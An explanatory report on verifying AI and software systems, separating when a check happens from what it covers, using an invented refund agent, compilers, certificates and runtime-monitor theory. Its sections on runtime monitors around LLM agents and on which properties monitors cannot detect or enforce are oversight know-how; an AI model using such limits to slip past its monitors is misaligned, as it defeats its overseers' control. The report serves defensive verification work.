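# Verifying AI systems at design time, at runtime and after the fact: when a check happens and what it covers

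## What a check is, when it happens and what it covers

Verification means establishing, by proof, test or measurement, whether a system or one of its outputs meets a stated requirement. For example, a company may put a chatbot through a few hundred sample questions before release, place a filter between the chatbot and its customers once it is live, and hire an auditor a year later to read the records. Each of these is a check, made at a different time. A check can cover a single answer or the way the system behaves across all its answers.

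The definition of verification long predates current AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary uses the wording of ISO 9000:2015, an international standard on quality management, which defines verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that something fulfils its specified requirements. This definition doesn't limit when the check happens. An older software standard, IEEE 1012-2004, explicitly extends verification to operation and maintenance as well as development; *Verification*, a US Department of Energy definitions page, reproduces the passage. Checking a live system or its records is therefore verification in the ordinary engineering sense, though many people associate the word with a proof completed in advance.

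An invented example, an online shop that uses an AI agent to grant refunds, helps to keep the terms apart. A language model reads each customer's request, looks up the order and proposes either a refund amount or no refund. A payment module, a short conventional program, receives the proposal and pays the money. Vendors already have similar set-ups in mind. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, illustrates its product for controlling agents with a rule that lets a user called "refund-agent" process refunds of less than 500 dollars.

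### Specifications, cases and traces

A specification is the stated requirement against which someone verifies a system. The shop's specification has three parts: no refund exceeds 200 dollars, refunds total at most 10,000 dollars a day, and approval rates differ little between customer groups, such as customers who write in English and those who write in Spanish. "Little" is too vague to measure against, so suppose the shop sets the limit at five percentage points.

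A case is one unit of the system's work, whether a decision, an output, an action or a single run. For the refund agent, a case is one request, from its arrival until the shop pays or refuses. Someone has to choose the unit and keep to it. If the shop counted a whole day of trading as one case, the daily total would become a fact about one case, and several of the distinctions below would change.

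A trace is the sequence of events in one run of the system. For example, the request arrives, the model looks up the order, the model proposes 80 dollars, and the module pays 80 dollars. Some traces are recorded in a log, but a proof must also cover traces that are merely possible. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that run on large language models, defines a safety property as a formula that a finite trace either satisfies or fails. The formula is written in a logic that can express the order of events. One of the survey's examples is that authentication must come before access to data. For the shop, a similar property might be that the module never pays before the model has looked up the order.

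*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the inputs and outputs of the strictest kind of check. The verifier takes a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and the property Φ that the system should have. It returns yes if S satisfies Φ in E, and no otherwise. A no usually comes with an error trace, which is one execution in which the property fails, and some tools attach a proof to a yes.

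For the 200-dollar limit, S is the code of the payment module, E is everything the language model might send it, including nonsense, and Φ is the requirement that no payment exceeds 200 dollars. Suppose the module compares the amount with 200 before converting it to dollars. The verifier then returns "no" with an error trace in which the module receives a proposal to pay 190 pounds, compares 190 with 200, approves the payment, converts the amount and pays about 250 dollars. A programmer can see the mistake in the trace and swap the two steps.

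For checks on the language model itself, NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future standard on evaluating AI, notes that formal verification of large models is not generally achievable and that results will often show tendencies or likelihoods. It treats testing as one of many evaluation methods, and one of its examples is scoring a system on how many inputs from a fixed dataset receive the expected response. Verification, as defined above, therefore has to include tests and measurements as well as proofs. Not everyone uses the word this way, and the official definitions are not settled. The planned standard was still an outline when NIST updated its project page in August 2026. That same month, a separate NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), asked the public for comments on how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification for AI.

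A checker is whatever does the accepting and rejecting, whether a program, a person or a second model. A sound checker never accepts something that breaks the specification, but it may reject things that meet it. For example, a program that refuses every refund above 150 dollars is a sound checker for the 200-dollar limit. A second language model that catches 99 in 100 improper refunds is not sound, though the shop may still find it useful. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that refuses every refund is sound. Combining it with completeness, which means accepting everything that meets the specification, is harder, and for some problems no checker can manage both. Seshia and colleagues expect that for AI-based systems in general even yes-or-no specifications will probably be undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle every instance. Engineers must then either narrow the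 problem to a tractable class or accept methods that are unsound or incomplete.

### Whether the requirement is the right one

A sound checker can still check a system against a bad specification. Validation addresses this by checking whether the system meets the requirements of its intended use. NIST's *attribute validation* entry gives the ISO definition, which differs from the one for verification mainly in adding the words "for a specific intended use or application". SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, part of a reference work on systems engineering, summarizes verification as having built the system right, and engineers like to describe validation as having built the right system.

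Suppose the shop starts selling laptops at 900 dollars. The payment module correctly enforces the 200-dollar limit, so it passes verification, but no customer with a dead laptop can get a full refund. Further checks of the module against the limit would not reveal the problem. Finding it requires knowing what the shop sells and what its customers are owed. According to NIST's outline, validation requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the organisation's own requirements. Everything below is limited to verification and takes the specification as given.

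### Universal claims and aggregate properties

A case-level property is a requirement that can be judged true or false of a single case on its own, such as "this refund is at most 200 dollars". A system-level property is a requirement on the system's behaviour as a whole. There are two kinds of system-level property, which need separate names.

A universal claim is a claim that every possible case meets a case-level requirement. An example is "No refund ever exceeds 200 dollars." If φ(c) means "the refund in case c is at most 200 dollars" and C is the set of all cases that could arise, the claim is that φ(c) holds for every c in C.

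An aggregate property is a requirement on many cases together, such as a limit on a total, an error rate or a gap between groups. It has the form f(c₁, …, cₙ) ≤ t, where f is a calculation over n cases and t is a threshold. For the shop's daily limit, f adds up the day's refunds and t is 10,000 dollars.

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, includes an example of each for vehicles in its list of what people mean by safety. The first is that an autonomous car never drives above the speed limit, and the second is the number of miles driven without an accident.

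A single refund of 201 dollars refutes the universal claim, but the agent can break the daily limit without any one refund being at fault. If it grants 51 refunds of 199 dollars in one day, each is within the 200-dollar limit, but together they exceed the daily limit, at 10,149 dollars. A violation of the approval-gap limit is even harder to trace to a single case. If 500 customers write in each language and the agent approves 400 of the English requests and 300 of the Spanish ones, the approval rates are 80 and 60 per cent. That gap is four times the permitted one, yet a reviewer who reads the 200 Spanish refusals one at a time might find each of them defensible.

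Aggregates can also be less strict than universal claims. A rule that at most 1 per cent of decisions may be wrong permits up to ten wrong decisions in a thousand. Another aggregate is what Dantas and colleagues call the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly with a plan that also satisfies the safety property. The rate describes the whole set of tasks, although each task can be judged on its own.

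The notation also differs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, considers past-time linear temporal logic, a standard logic for monitoring whose formulas are true or false at each moment depending on what has happened so far. The logic can express a rule that an alarm must sound within a fixed number of steps. But it can't add numbers, so a limit on the rate of false positives over a rolling window needs either a special encoding or a richer language with arithmetic. The shop's approval gap would be hard to express for the same reason.

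### Three times and two scopes

A design-time check is complete before the system goes into use. A runtime check happens during operation, early enough to affect what the system does next. A post hoc check examines records of behaviour that has already ended.

A runtime check must be able to affect what happens next. An alarm at noon about the morning's refunds cannot recover that money, but it counts as a runtime check because it can stop the afternoon's refunds. A borderline example is a mode in AWS's control product that only logs what a rule would have decided and lets the request proceed. The rule evaluates live traffic, but if nobody at the shop reads the log until the following month, the check is post hoc.

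Each time can go with either scope, and the refund agent has at least one check for every combination.

| | One case | The system's behaviour as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| **Design time** | Staff run 500 stored requests with known answers and mark each result | An engineer proves that the payment module never pays more than 200 dollars |
| **Runtime** | A program tests each refund against the limit before the module pays | A counter keeps the day's running total; an alarm watches the approval gap live |
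| **Post hoc** | An investigator reconstructs one disputed refund from the log | An auditor computes the approval gap every quarter |

The 500 stored requests are in the left-hand column because each has its own right answer, so the agent passes or fails each one. If the shop then reports that the agent got 480 of them right, that statement belongs in the right-hand column, since 96 per cent is a rate. The same test can support both kinds of statement, and the table sorts checks by what they are meant to judge.

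The proof covers every proposal the language model could send. It is feasible because the module is short and conventional. It does not establish whether a customer deserved the refund.

At runtime, the limit on each refund can be checked without a record of earlier refunds. AWS describes a gateway that intercepts every request from an agent to a tool and evaluates it against the rules before granting access. According to AWS's page on temporal policies, the ordinary rules consider only the current request. A limit on the running total also requires a record of earlier refunds, because a refund of 150 dollars may be within the limit in the morning but exceed it by the afternoon. For such rules AWS has a second language, Dogwood, which can refer to earlier events in a session. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, lists rules tied to clock boundaries among the features still to come, which suggests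 that Dogwood could not yet directly express a limit that resets at midnight, as the shop's does. The alarm on the approval gap needs counts of approvals and refusals for each group, for instance over the last thousand decisions.

Someone investigating a disputed refund reads one trace, from the customer's message through the model's proposal to the payment, and compares it with the shop's rules. The quarterly audit needs the whole log, including the refusals, because a shop that records only the payments it makes cannot compute an approval rate.

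### Two ambiguous words

In this literature, "before" can mean before deployment, as with a design-time check, or before a plan is executed. Dantas and colleagues sort studies by when verification happens relative to a plan's execution, and their "pre-execution verification" examines a whole plan before the agent takes its first action. Suppose the refund agent has been live for months and plans to look up an order, confirm the return and refund 80 dollars. A checker that reads this plan and can stop it is pre-execution in their scheme. This report calls it a runtime check because the system is in operation and the result affects what the system does next.

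The mismatch also runs the other way. Four of the six studies that Dantas and colleagues class as post hoc are benchmarks, such as AgentHarm and AgentBench, which score an agent's run after it ends. A developer who runs a benchmark before release is doing a design-time check in the sense used here, as the shop does with its 500 stored requests. We can therefore learn little from their count of 15 pre-execution studies, 8 runtime and 6 post hoc, out of 38, about how research divides between work before and after deployment.

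"System-level" also has more than one meaning. Seshia and colleagues use it for a specification on the entire product, or at least a large part of it, rather than on the machine-learning component alone. Their example is the requirement that a car keep a minimum distance from any object, which mentions no component. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) likewise distinguishes system-level techniques from component-level ones. In this report, "system-level" refers to behaviour over many cases, regardless of how much of the product is involved. Whether a particular customer received the right refund is therefore a case-level question, even though the answer depends on both the language model and the payment module. The proof about the payment module examines a single component, but it supports the system-level claim that no refund ever exceeds 200 dollars, provided that the shop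 has no other way of paying refunds.

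## Why the time of a check does not settle its scope

People often assume that engineers can prove things about every possible run before deployment, but that checks at runtime or afterwards can only judge the runs that happened. According to a US National Science Foundation grant abstract reproduced in the database Grantome, a program checker gives a probabilistic guarantee for the one input at hand, whereas formal verification establishes correctness on all inputs before the program runs. *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) compares runtime monitoring with model checking, which searches the states a system could reach. A monitor observes only the states the system visits, so its overall guarantees are weaker.

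This is a fair description of much ordinary practice, but it is a mistake to treat it as a definition and infer what a check covers from when it took place. If the shop announces that it checked the refund agent before launch, customers still don't know whether the shop proved something about every refund or tested the agent on 500 stored requests.

### The argument in three premises

The argument that time and scope are separate choices does not seem to have a single originator, though parts of it appear in several of the works below. It has three premises:

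1. The scope of a check depends on what its specification ranges over: one case, every possible case, or a calculation over many cases.
2. The time of a check depends on when someone gathers the evidence and gives the verdict.
3. Every pairing of a time with a scope has real instances.

If all three premises are true, we cannot infer a check's scope from its time. The third premise is necessary because two features can have different definitions and still always occur together. For example, having three sides and having three angles are different features of a polygon, but no polygon has only one of them.

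Contracts in programming help explain the first two premises. A contract states what must be true before and after a piece of code runs. One condition in the payment module's contract could be that the amount paid is at most 200 dollars. According to *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2019), programmers can check a contract at runtime and can also use it to reason about whole components. The shop could therefore test the condition on each payment or prove it for all payments. The condition is worded the same way in both cases, so anyone who reports a check also has to say which payments the verdict covers.

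At each stage, some checks cover a single case and others cover many. Before deployment, developers score single runs of an agent on benchmarks such as AgentHarm, and compiler writers prove theorems about every program they might compile. During operation, a filter can judge one output, while drift detection looks for changes in the distribution of incoming data, which no single input can reveal. After the fact, a language model can grade one finished trace, and an auditor can use a year of records to measure calibration. A system is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) lists both drift detection and calibration among its checks for the Act.

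Some of these pairings are harder or weaker than others. A monitor cannot establish a claim about all runs just by observing a thousand of them, and several other pairings have formal limits. The argument requires only that the time of a check does not determine its scope.

### Three ways to trust a compiler

Compilers are the clearest case, because computer scientists have secured much the same requirement for them in three different ways. A compiler translates a programmer's source code into code that a machine can run. The shop's engineer proved that the source code of the payment module never pays more than 200 dollars, but if the compiler mistranslates the comparison with that limit, the running module could still pay 250.

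The shop wants the compiled code C to satisfy the requirement Spec. It can show that the source program S satisfies Spec and that C behaves as S does, or it can prove directly that C satisfies Spec.

**A verified compiler.** CompCert translates a large subset of the C language into assembly code for PowerPC, a processor popular in avionics. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, describes how his team proved it correct with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs mechanically. The theorem has this form:

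for all S and C, if Comp(S) = OK(C), then S ≈ C

Here Comp(S) = OK(C) means that the compiler accepts S and produces C, and ≈ means that compilation preserved the program's behaviour. In one version of that requirement, if S can never go wrong (by dividing by zero, for instance), then C does nothing observable that S could not also have done. The compiler may report an error instead of producing code, but it never silently produces incorrect code. The team proved this once, and the proof covers every program compiled later.

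Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, in *Translation Validation* (1998), proposed checking each compilation after it happens. They worried that proofs about compilers "freeze" the design, since even a minor revision means redoing the proof. Their analyser receives the source program and the compiled code. If it can show that the code correctly implements the source, it writes out a proof, which a much simpler program then checks. If it can't, it produces a counterexample in which the two behave differently.

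The worked example is a program that reads a number and counts down to 1 before it accepts another. If the inputs are 3 and then 5, it outputs 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 and so on. The compiler turns this into a loop in C. The analyser must show that, for every possible stream of inputs, the values at one fixed point in the loop form a sequence that the source program could have produced. So the analyser checks only one compilation, but its result covers all runs of the compiled program.

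In proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program also provides a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety policy. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes how the recipient can quickly validate the proof without trusting the supplier. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee) applies the idea to operating systems. The kernel, the core of the operating system, publishes a policy and validates the proof that comes with each program. If the proof is valid, the program needs no safety checks while it runs.

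The three methods overlap only partly. Leroy points out that proof-carrying code directly proves that the compiled code C meets some Spec, such as never touching memory that belongs to another program. It does not try to show that C behaves like the source program S. All three methods can establish a requirement like memory safety, but users of a verified compiler or a validator must also establish it for S.

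| | When the check happens | Compilations it covers | Runs of the compiled program it covers | What users must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verified compiler** | Once, before anyone uses the compiler | All | All | The proof assistant, the formal definitions of both languages and any unproved parts of the compiler |
| **Translation validation** | After each compilation, before anyone uses the code | One | All | The validator and the formal definitions of both languages |
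| **Proof-carrying code** | When the code arrives, before it runs | One | All | The recipient's proof checker and the safety policy |

The table needs two columns for scope because a translation validator checks two systems, and its scope is different for each. It is a case-level check on the compiler, because each compilation is one case, but it supports a universal claim about the compiled program. Its time also depends on the system. It is a runtime check on the compiler, since a bad verdict can block the output, and a design-time check on the compiled program, which nobody has run yet. Describing the time or scope of a check is therefore incomplete without specifying the system being checked.

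CompCert's proof leaves some steps to be trusted. When Leroy described the compiler, its parser was unverified, and so were the assembler and linker that produce the final executable. A validator can have bugs too, so Pnueli and colleagues made the last step, the proof checker, simple enough to verify almost by reading it. Leroy's alternative is to prove the validator correct. A compiler that releases only what a proven validator accepts then meets the same definition as a verified compiler, even if nobody has proved anything about how it translates. Checks on single cases can therefore support a universal claim when, as here, a gate blocks every output that fails.

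A proof also depends on its model of the world. Rinard (2026), in *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler*, describes a bug in Axon, a compiler that an AI coding agent wrote under his supervision. Axon stored values in x18, a processor register that macOS reserves for itself on Apple's ARM chips. The formal model covered the hardware but not the operating system's conventions, so a correctness proof could easily have missed the bug. An ordinary test exposed it when a program compiled by Axon gave a different result from a reference version.

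The choice between these methods can then depend on how much work each one takes. In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (Rinard, 2026), a coding agent built the same three compiler optimizations twice. One version of each had a proof that it was always correct. The other produced a certificate with every compilation, and a proven checker accepted or rejected it. The first method took between 7.6 and 19.9 times as much of the agent's working time as the second, or between 3.5 and 4.3 times as much if we include the work on the shared checker.

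Certificates add time to each compilation instead, and checking them took longer than optimizing the code and generating the certificate. Even so, the proved optimizations weren't always faster. On the benchmark that took longest to compile, one took nearly ten times as long as its unproved version and the certificate check together. Rinard attributes the slowdown to the agent choosing algorithms that were easier to prove correct. The experiment involved a single supervisor and a compiler for a fairly simple language, so the ratios could be quite different in other projects.

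### Program checkers and certificates

Similar methods exist well beyond compilers. *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) introduced program checking for cases where it is hard to prove a program correct. *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, by Mori and Itoh, summarizes the definition. Suppose a program P is meant to compute a function f. A checker receives an input x and may also run P on other inputs. If P is correct, the checker very probably outputs "correct" whatever x is. If P gives the wrong answer on x, the checker very probably outputs "incorrect".

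The definition leaves open what the checker reports when P is right on x but wrong elsewhere. Suppose a multiplication program answers 408 for 17 × 24. A checker might also run it on 10 × 24 and 7 × 24 and check that the results add up to 408. If the program answers 240 and 170, the sum is 410, and the checker reports a fault even though 408 was right. A real checker needs further tests, because a program that answered 0 to everything would pass this comparison.

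Apart from a small chance of error, "correct" means that this one answer is right, while "incorrect" means that the program is wrong on at least one input, which refutes the claim that it is right on every input. The checker gives both verdicts at runtime, so the contrast in the grant abstract is too simple.

A certifying algorithm makes checking easier by returning evidence with each answer. Suppose a program classifies 8,051 as composite (a product of smaller whole numbers) and returns 83 as the certificate. Anyone can divide 8,051 by 83 and get exactly 97. This proves that 8,051 is composite, regardless of how the program found the factor or how many other numbers it gets wrong.

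A claim that a number is prime needs a different certificate, since there is no factor to show. Bowers and Ludäscher, in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce a Pratt certificate. For a number N, this certificate lists the prime factors of N − 1 and gives a number a with two properties:

- a^(N−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by N.
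- a^((N−1)/p) does not leave remainder 1 for any prime factor p of N − 1.

For N = 11, the prime factors of 10 are 2 and 5, and a = 2 works. When divided by 11, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves remainder 1, while 2⁵ leaves 10 and 2² leaves 4. The number in their example was 474,397,531. Subtracting 1 gives 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³, so a reader needs to check only five powers. Trial division would test divisors up to about 21,781.

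A certificate has the same scope whenever someone checks it. The factor 83 is evidence about only one number, and it is equally good evidence before the program's release, when the program answers, or ten years later when someone finds the answer in an archive.

Other certificates cover every run of a program. Beyer's *Safeguarding AI-Based Software Development and Verification using Witnesses* describes files called verification witnesses, in which a verification tool records facts that help a separate tool re-establish its verdict. In his example, a short program reads and adds up at most 255 numbers, each no larger than 255, and the sum must never exceed 65,025. The witness contains an invariant, a statement about the program's state that is true at the start and remains true after every step. Slightly simplified, the invariant is that after i numbers the sum is at most 255 × i, and i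 is at most 255.

The validator checks the following:

- At the start, no numbers have arrived and the sum is 0, so the invariant is true.
- Each step adds at most 255 to the sum and exactly 1 to i, and the program stops by the time i reaches 255, so the invariant stays true.
- The sum therefore never exceeds 255 × 255, which is 65,025.

A validator can check the invariants in a correctness witness for every possible input without running the program. Beyer argues that invariants from an AI model are safe to use if a validator checks them, since an incorrect invariant would fail the check. An investigator with the archived code could still validate the witness years after the owner retired the program, and this post hoc check would also cover every possible input.

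All of this relies on the checker being right, and writing result checkers is itself error-prone. For that reason, researchers applied formal methods to checkers from LEDA, a commercial library for combinatorial and geometric computing. *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?* (2004) describes these case studies.

### How published classifications handle time and scope

Dantas and colleagues sort research on LLM agents by the stage of the pipeline it concerns, the moment of verification and the formal method behind it. They call these dimensions orthogonal but add that they correlate in practice. They don't treat scope as a separate dimension, and instead give each of the "verification moments" its own unit: the whole plan before execution, each action or at most a few steps ahead at runtime, and the complete trace afterwards.

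This merges time with scope, which causes problems even for studies in the survey. For example, the survey classes static analysis of an agent's workflow graph as pre-execution verification. Such an analysis can cover every route the graph allows, which is a much broader claim than a verdict on one plan. The shop's running total doesn't fit well either, because its counter works at runtime but covers a day's refunds rather than an action or the next few steps.

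Buscemi and colleagues classify checks by type (controls, such as documentation and oversight procedures, or tests) and by target (data, models, processes or the final product). They say that both types can apply at any stage of the AI lifecycle, so they don't infer when a check happens from its type. But their classification has no separate dimension for scope either. Their list includes both audit trails, which let someone reconstruct a single decision, and calibration, which is meaningful only over many answers. Someone using the list would have to work out the scope of each check separately.

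*Defining and executing temporal constraints for evaluating engineering artifact compliance* (2023) gives an older classification for checking engineering work against regulations. It separates design time from run time and counts checks made after the fact on a recorded trace as run time. That grouping is reasonable for classifying checks by the evidence they use, since a live monitor and an auditor may read the same events. The difference matters for the shop, though, because only the live monitor can stop the next refund. The same paper notes that most runtime methods for checking processes can also work at design time, which supports the view that a method is not tied to a particular time.

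*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) gives the clearest statement of scope. It proposes a design for LLM agents that places separate verifiers around the model. Afoud and Wu say that their checks decide whether one artifact of one execution meets a condition, and they claim no formal guarantees about all executions. One such check tests whether the answer appears anywhere in the material the agent retrieved.

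Yet they also claim that every possible run of the design must end within a bounded number of steps, either with an accepted answer or with a refusal that identifies the level where the run failed. They reason that each level allows only a fixed number of rejections and that ordinary program logic controls every transition, whatever the language model does. The bound limits steps rather than time, so a model call that never returned could still leave the agent hanging. In their pilot study, which left out one of the planned levels, the best configuration answered eight of ten questions and declined the other two. The two configurations without verifiers answered none.

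VReAct does follow the usual pattern, since its design supports a universal claim and its runtime checks cover individual cases. But Afoud and Wu state the scope of their checks, so readers don't have to infer it from the timing. The claim that VReAct will stop applies to every run, while the checks on its answers do not.

### Is a universal claim just many case-level claims?

Someone might doubt that scope is a real distinction, because a universal claim can be read as a long list of claims about single cases. On this reading, "no refund ever exceeds 200 dollars" means only that the first refund doesn't, the second doesn't, and so on.

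Tests can amount to a proof when the set of possible cases is small and closed. If a module's output depends only on an input with 256 possible values, an engineer can try all 256. Most systems have far more possible cases than anyone can try, so a record of successes covers only the cases in that record.

Rinard explains that an early version of one optimization in Axon assumed that a variable set to a constant inside a loop keeps that value throughout the loop. This is true only if the loop gives the variable no other value. The certificate checker accepted the optimization where the assumption held and rejected it elsewhere. Someone who looked only at the accepted compilations could have collected thousands of correct results and still been wrong to conclude that the optimization is always correct.

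A list of correct cases does not show that the list is complete, even when it is. Someone has to establish completeness separately, for instance by showing that no payment can bypass the check.

The sceptic's view fails altogether for aggregate properties such as the daily limit of 10,000 dollars, because no condition on single refunds is equivalent to that limit. If one were, any two batches within the limit would also be within it when combined, since every refund would still meet the condition. But 40 refunds of 150 dollars total 6,000 dollars, which is within the limit, and two such batches on the same day total 12,000 dollars, which exceeds it.

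The sceptic could reply by counting a whole day as one case, which makes the daily limit a case-level property. But "the shop never exceeds its limit on any day" is then a universal claim about days, including future days that the shop has not yet checked.

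## Limits on what can be checked at each time

The time of a check can determine whether it ever reaches a verdict, even though it doesn't determine the check's scope. Suppose the shop promises that every request will eventually get an answer. A live monitor can never show that the shop has broken this promise, because an answer could still arrive however long a customer has waited. It can't confirm the promise either, because there will always be more requests. An engineer might still prove before launch that the software answers every request. A critic of the independence argument could therefore say that time and scope are separate only in theory, since for some requirements the choice of time determines whether any check is possible.

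The critic is right about some requirements, and computer scientists have worked out in some detail which ones. Most of their results concern the evidence a checker has, such as part of a run, a complete run, several runs or the program itself. The timing of a check matters because it limits which of these are available.

We treat a system as the set S of all traces it could produce. A case-level property is a test on one trace, while a system-level property is a test on the whole set and may depend on how the traces compare with one another.

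These labels depend on what counts as one trace. The daily limit relates many traces if each request is a trace, but it is a test on one trace if a trace covers the whole day.

### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the standard definitions of two kinds of test on a single trace. It models an execution as an infinite sequence of states. If a program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property P is a set of such sequences.

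In a safety property, something bad must never happen, and if it does happen, a finite part of the run is enough to show it:

if σ is not in P, then for some i, no continuation of the first i states of σ is in P

The 200-dollar limit is a safety property. Once the module has paid 250 dollars, nothing that happens later can make the run comply.

In a liveness property, something good must eventually happen, and it is never too late:

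for every finite sequence α, some continuation β puts αβ in P

Alpern and Schneider's examples include termination and guaranteed service, in which every request eventually gets a response. The shop's promise to answer everyone is a case of guaranteed service.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. In "The agent answers every request and never pays more than 200 dollars", answering every request is the liveness part and the payment limit is the safety part. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so in principle any requirement can be split this way and its parts treated separately.

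The safety and liveness parts need different proofs. For safety, an engineer looks for an invariant. For liveness, the engineer usually looks for a quantity that keeps falling but can't fall forever. If the agent takes requests in order and finishes each one it starts, the number of people ahead of any given customer keeps falling until it reaches zero. This argument covers customers who haven't written in yet, which monitoring can't do however long it runs.

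### What a monitor can conclude

A live monitor has seen only a finite part of a run that may continue indefinitely. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) describes a logic with three verdicts for this situation. The verdict is "true" if every continuation satisfies the property, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "?" otherwise. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, includes a short proof that no later observation can change a "true" or "false" verdict.

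For some properties, a monitor can never move from "?" to a definite verdict. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a rule that every request must eventually be acknowledged. After any finite observation, the rest of the run could consist entirely of acknowledgements, which would satisfy the rule, or entirely of requests, which would violate it.

A property is monitorable if monitoring it can lead to a definite verdict, but researchers disagree about when a verdict must be possible. Amjad and colleagues compare several definitions. Weak monitorability requires only that at least one finite observation produce a verdict. A stricter definition, which *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) calls strong monitorability, requires that a verdict remain possible whatever has been observed so far.

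A rule can satisfy one of the two definitions but not the other. Suppose the rule is that either a manager signs off at the second step or the agent keeps sending status updates forever. If the manager signs off, the monitor can report success at once. If not, it will never reach a verdict, because the agent could always stop sending updates later or resume after a silence. The rule is weakly monitorable, but a shop using a monitor for it might wait indefinitely for a result.

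According to *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019), any sufficiently expressive specification language contains properties that cannot be monitored at runtime. *Time for Timed Monitorability* therefore advises engineers to check whether a property is monitorable before building a monitor for it.

A post hoc check of a closed request can show that "this customer eventually gets an answer" is false, which a monitor could not do while the request was open. The three-verdict logic assumes that the system's behaviour continues after observation stops. Once a request is closed, nothing more will happen, so if the file contains no answer, the customer didn't get one.

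### What a monitor can enforce

Preventing a violation is more useful than detecting it. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* asks which requirements a mechanism can enforce by watching a program's steps and halting the program just before a violation. Firewalls and most operating-system protection mechanisms work this way.

A watch-and-halt monitor can judge only the current run. It can't let a bad partial run continue on the chance that later steps will fix it, because the program might stop first. It must also reject every bad run after finitely many steps. Schneider showed that any requirement that meets these three conditions is a safety property, so this kind of monitor can enforce only safety properties.

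One of his examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The shop could use a similar rule to stop the agent from emailing outsiders after it has opened a customer's card details. The monitor starts in a "not opened" state, where every step is allowed, and moves to an "opened" state when the agent reads the card details. The "opened" state has no transition for an email to an outside address, so the monitor halts the agent before the email leaves.

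A deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. Schneider notes that "no user waits longer than a fixed maximum" is a safety property, whereas "no user waits forever" is not. If a shop promises an answer within 48 hours, a breach can be detected once 48 hours have passed without an answer.

Halting the agent would not get the customer an answer. A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refines Schneider's analysis by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The monitor can observe the 48th hour passing but cannot prevent it. It could warn a member of staff in hour 40, but keeping the promise would then depend on the staff.

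Monitors that can do more than halt a program can enforce more policies. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker study "edit automata", which can also suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. Suppose every payment must be followed by an entry in the audit log. A run breaks this rule after each payment until the entry appears. A monitor that can only halt the program must either let the payment through, at the risk that no entry follows, or block a payment that might have been in order. An edit automaton can hold the payment back while the agent carries on as if it had gone through. When the agent writes the entry, the monitor releases both. If the agent never writes it, the monitor never releases the payment.

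Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method works for renewal properties if a program can decide whether a finite run complies and if doing nothing counts as complying. With a renewal property, an infinite run complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite initial segments do. Renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties, such as a rule that any run that takes an action must eventually perform an audit.

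A runtime monitor that holds back an agent's actions until the run so far meets a requirement cannot enforce some ordinary requirements. Suppose the agent must eventually close every dispute it opens, but always opens the next one before closing the last. Every dispute gets closed, so the infinite run is valid. But the disputes are never all closed at once, so a monitor that waits for that would hold the agent's actions back forever.

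The method also works only for actions that can be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the real reply and then decide whether to send the email. In the refund example, the monitor can delay a payment, but it can't delay a question to the customer if the agent needs the answer to continue.

Schneider's theorem places no such limit on proofs. He excludes compilers and theorem provers from his class of mechanisms because they analyse the program itself and can therefore use information about all its possible runs. A tool that analysed the code while the system was running would also fall outside the theorem. The limit comes from relying on observation alone, which is common in runtime checks but not required.

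### Requirements that relate several runs

Some requirements apply to a system's whole set of traces rather than to each trace separately. Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for such a requirement. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the system's own set of traces is one of them. Their examples include secure information flow and service level agreements, which are contracts that set performance targets for a service.

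Non-interference is a requirement on information flow. It means that secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider can observe. Ho, Zhou and Jones (2019) give a closely related formula that compares two runs, a and b:

for all runs a and b, if I_a = I_b at every step, then O_a = O_b at every step

For this example, let I stand for the inputs that the outsider may know and O for the outputs that the outsider can observe.

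Suppose customer files record disabilities, and refund decisions must not depend on them. One refused refund can't show a violation, because the agent might have refused the same request from anyone. But if the log also shows that the agent approved an otherwise identical request from a customer with a different entry in that field, the two runs together violate the rule. Exact pairs will be rare in a log. Testers can create them before launch by changing that field and running the request again, and a live system can do the same with a second copy of the agent. The rule counts any difference in the decision as a violation, but if the agent picks its words or decisions partly at random, two runs can differ even with the same entry in the file. Testers would therefore need to fix the randomness or compare many runs.

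A watch-and-halt monitor can even cause a system to violate this kind of requirement. Blocking more runs never breaks a safety property, but Schneider notes that a subset of a system's runs can leak information even when the full set doesn't. If the monitor blocked refunds only for customers with a disability on file, each refusal would reveal something about the customer. The shop could instead enforce the stronger rule that the agent never reads the disability field. This safety property would prevent the leak but also rule out harmless uses, such as sending a letter in large print.

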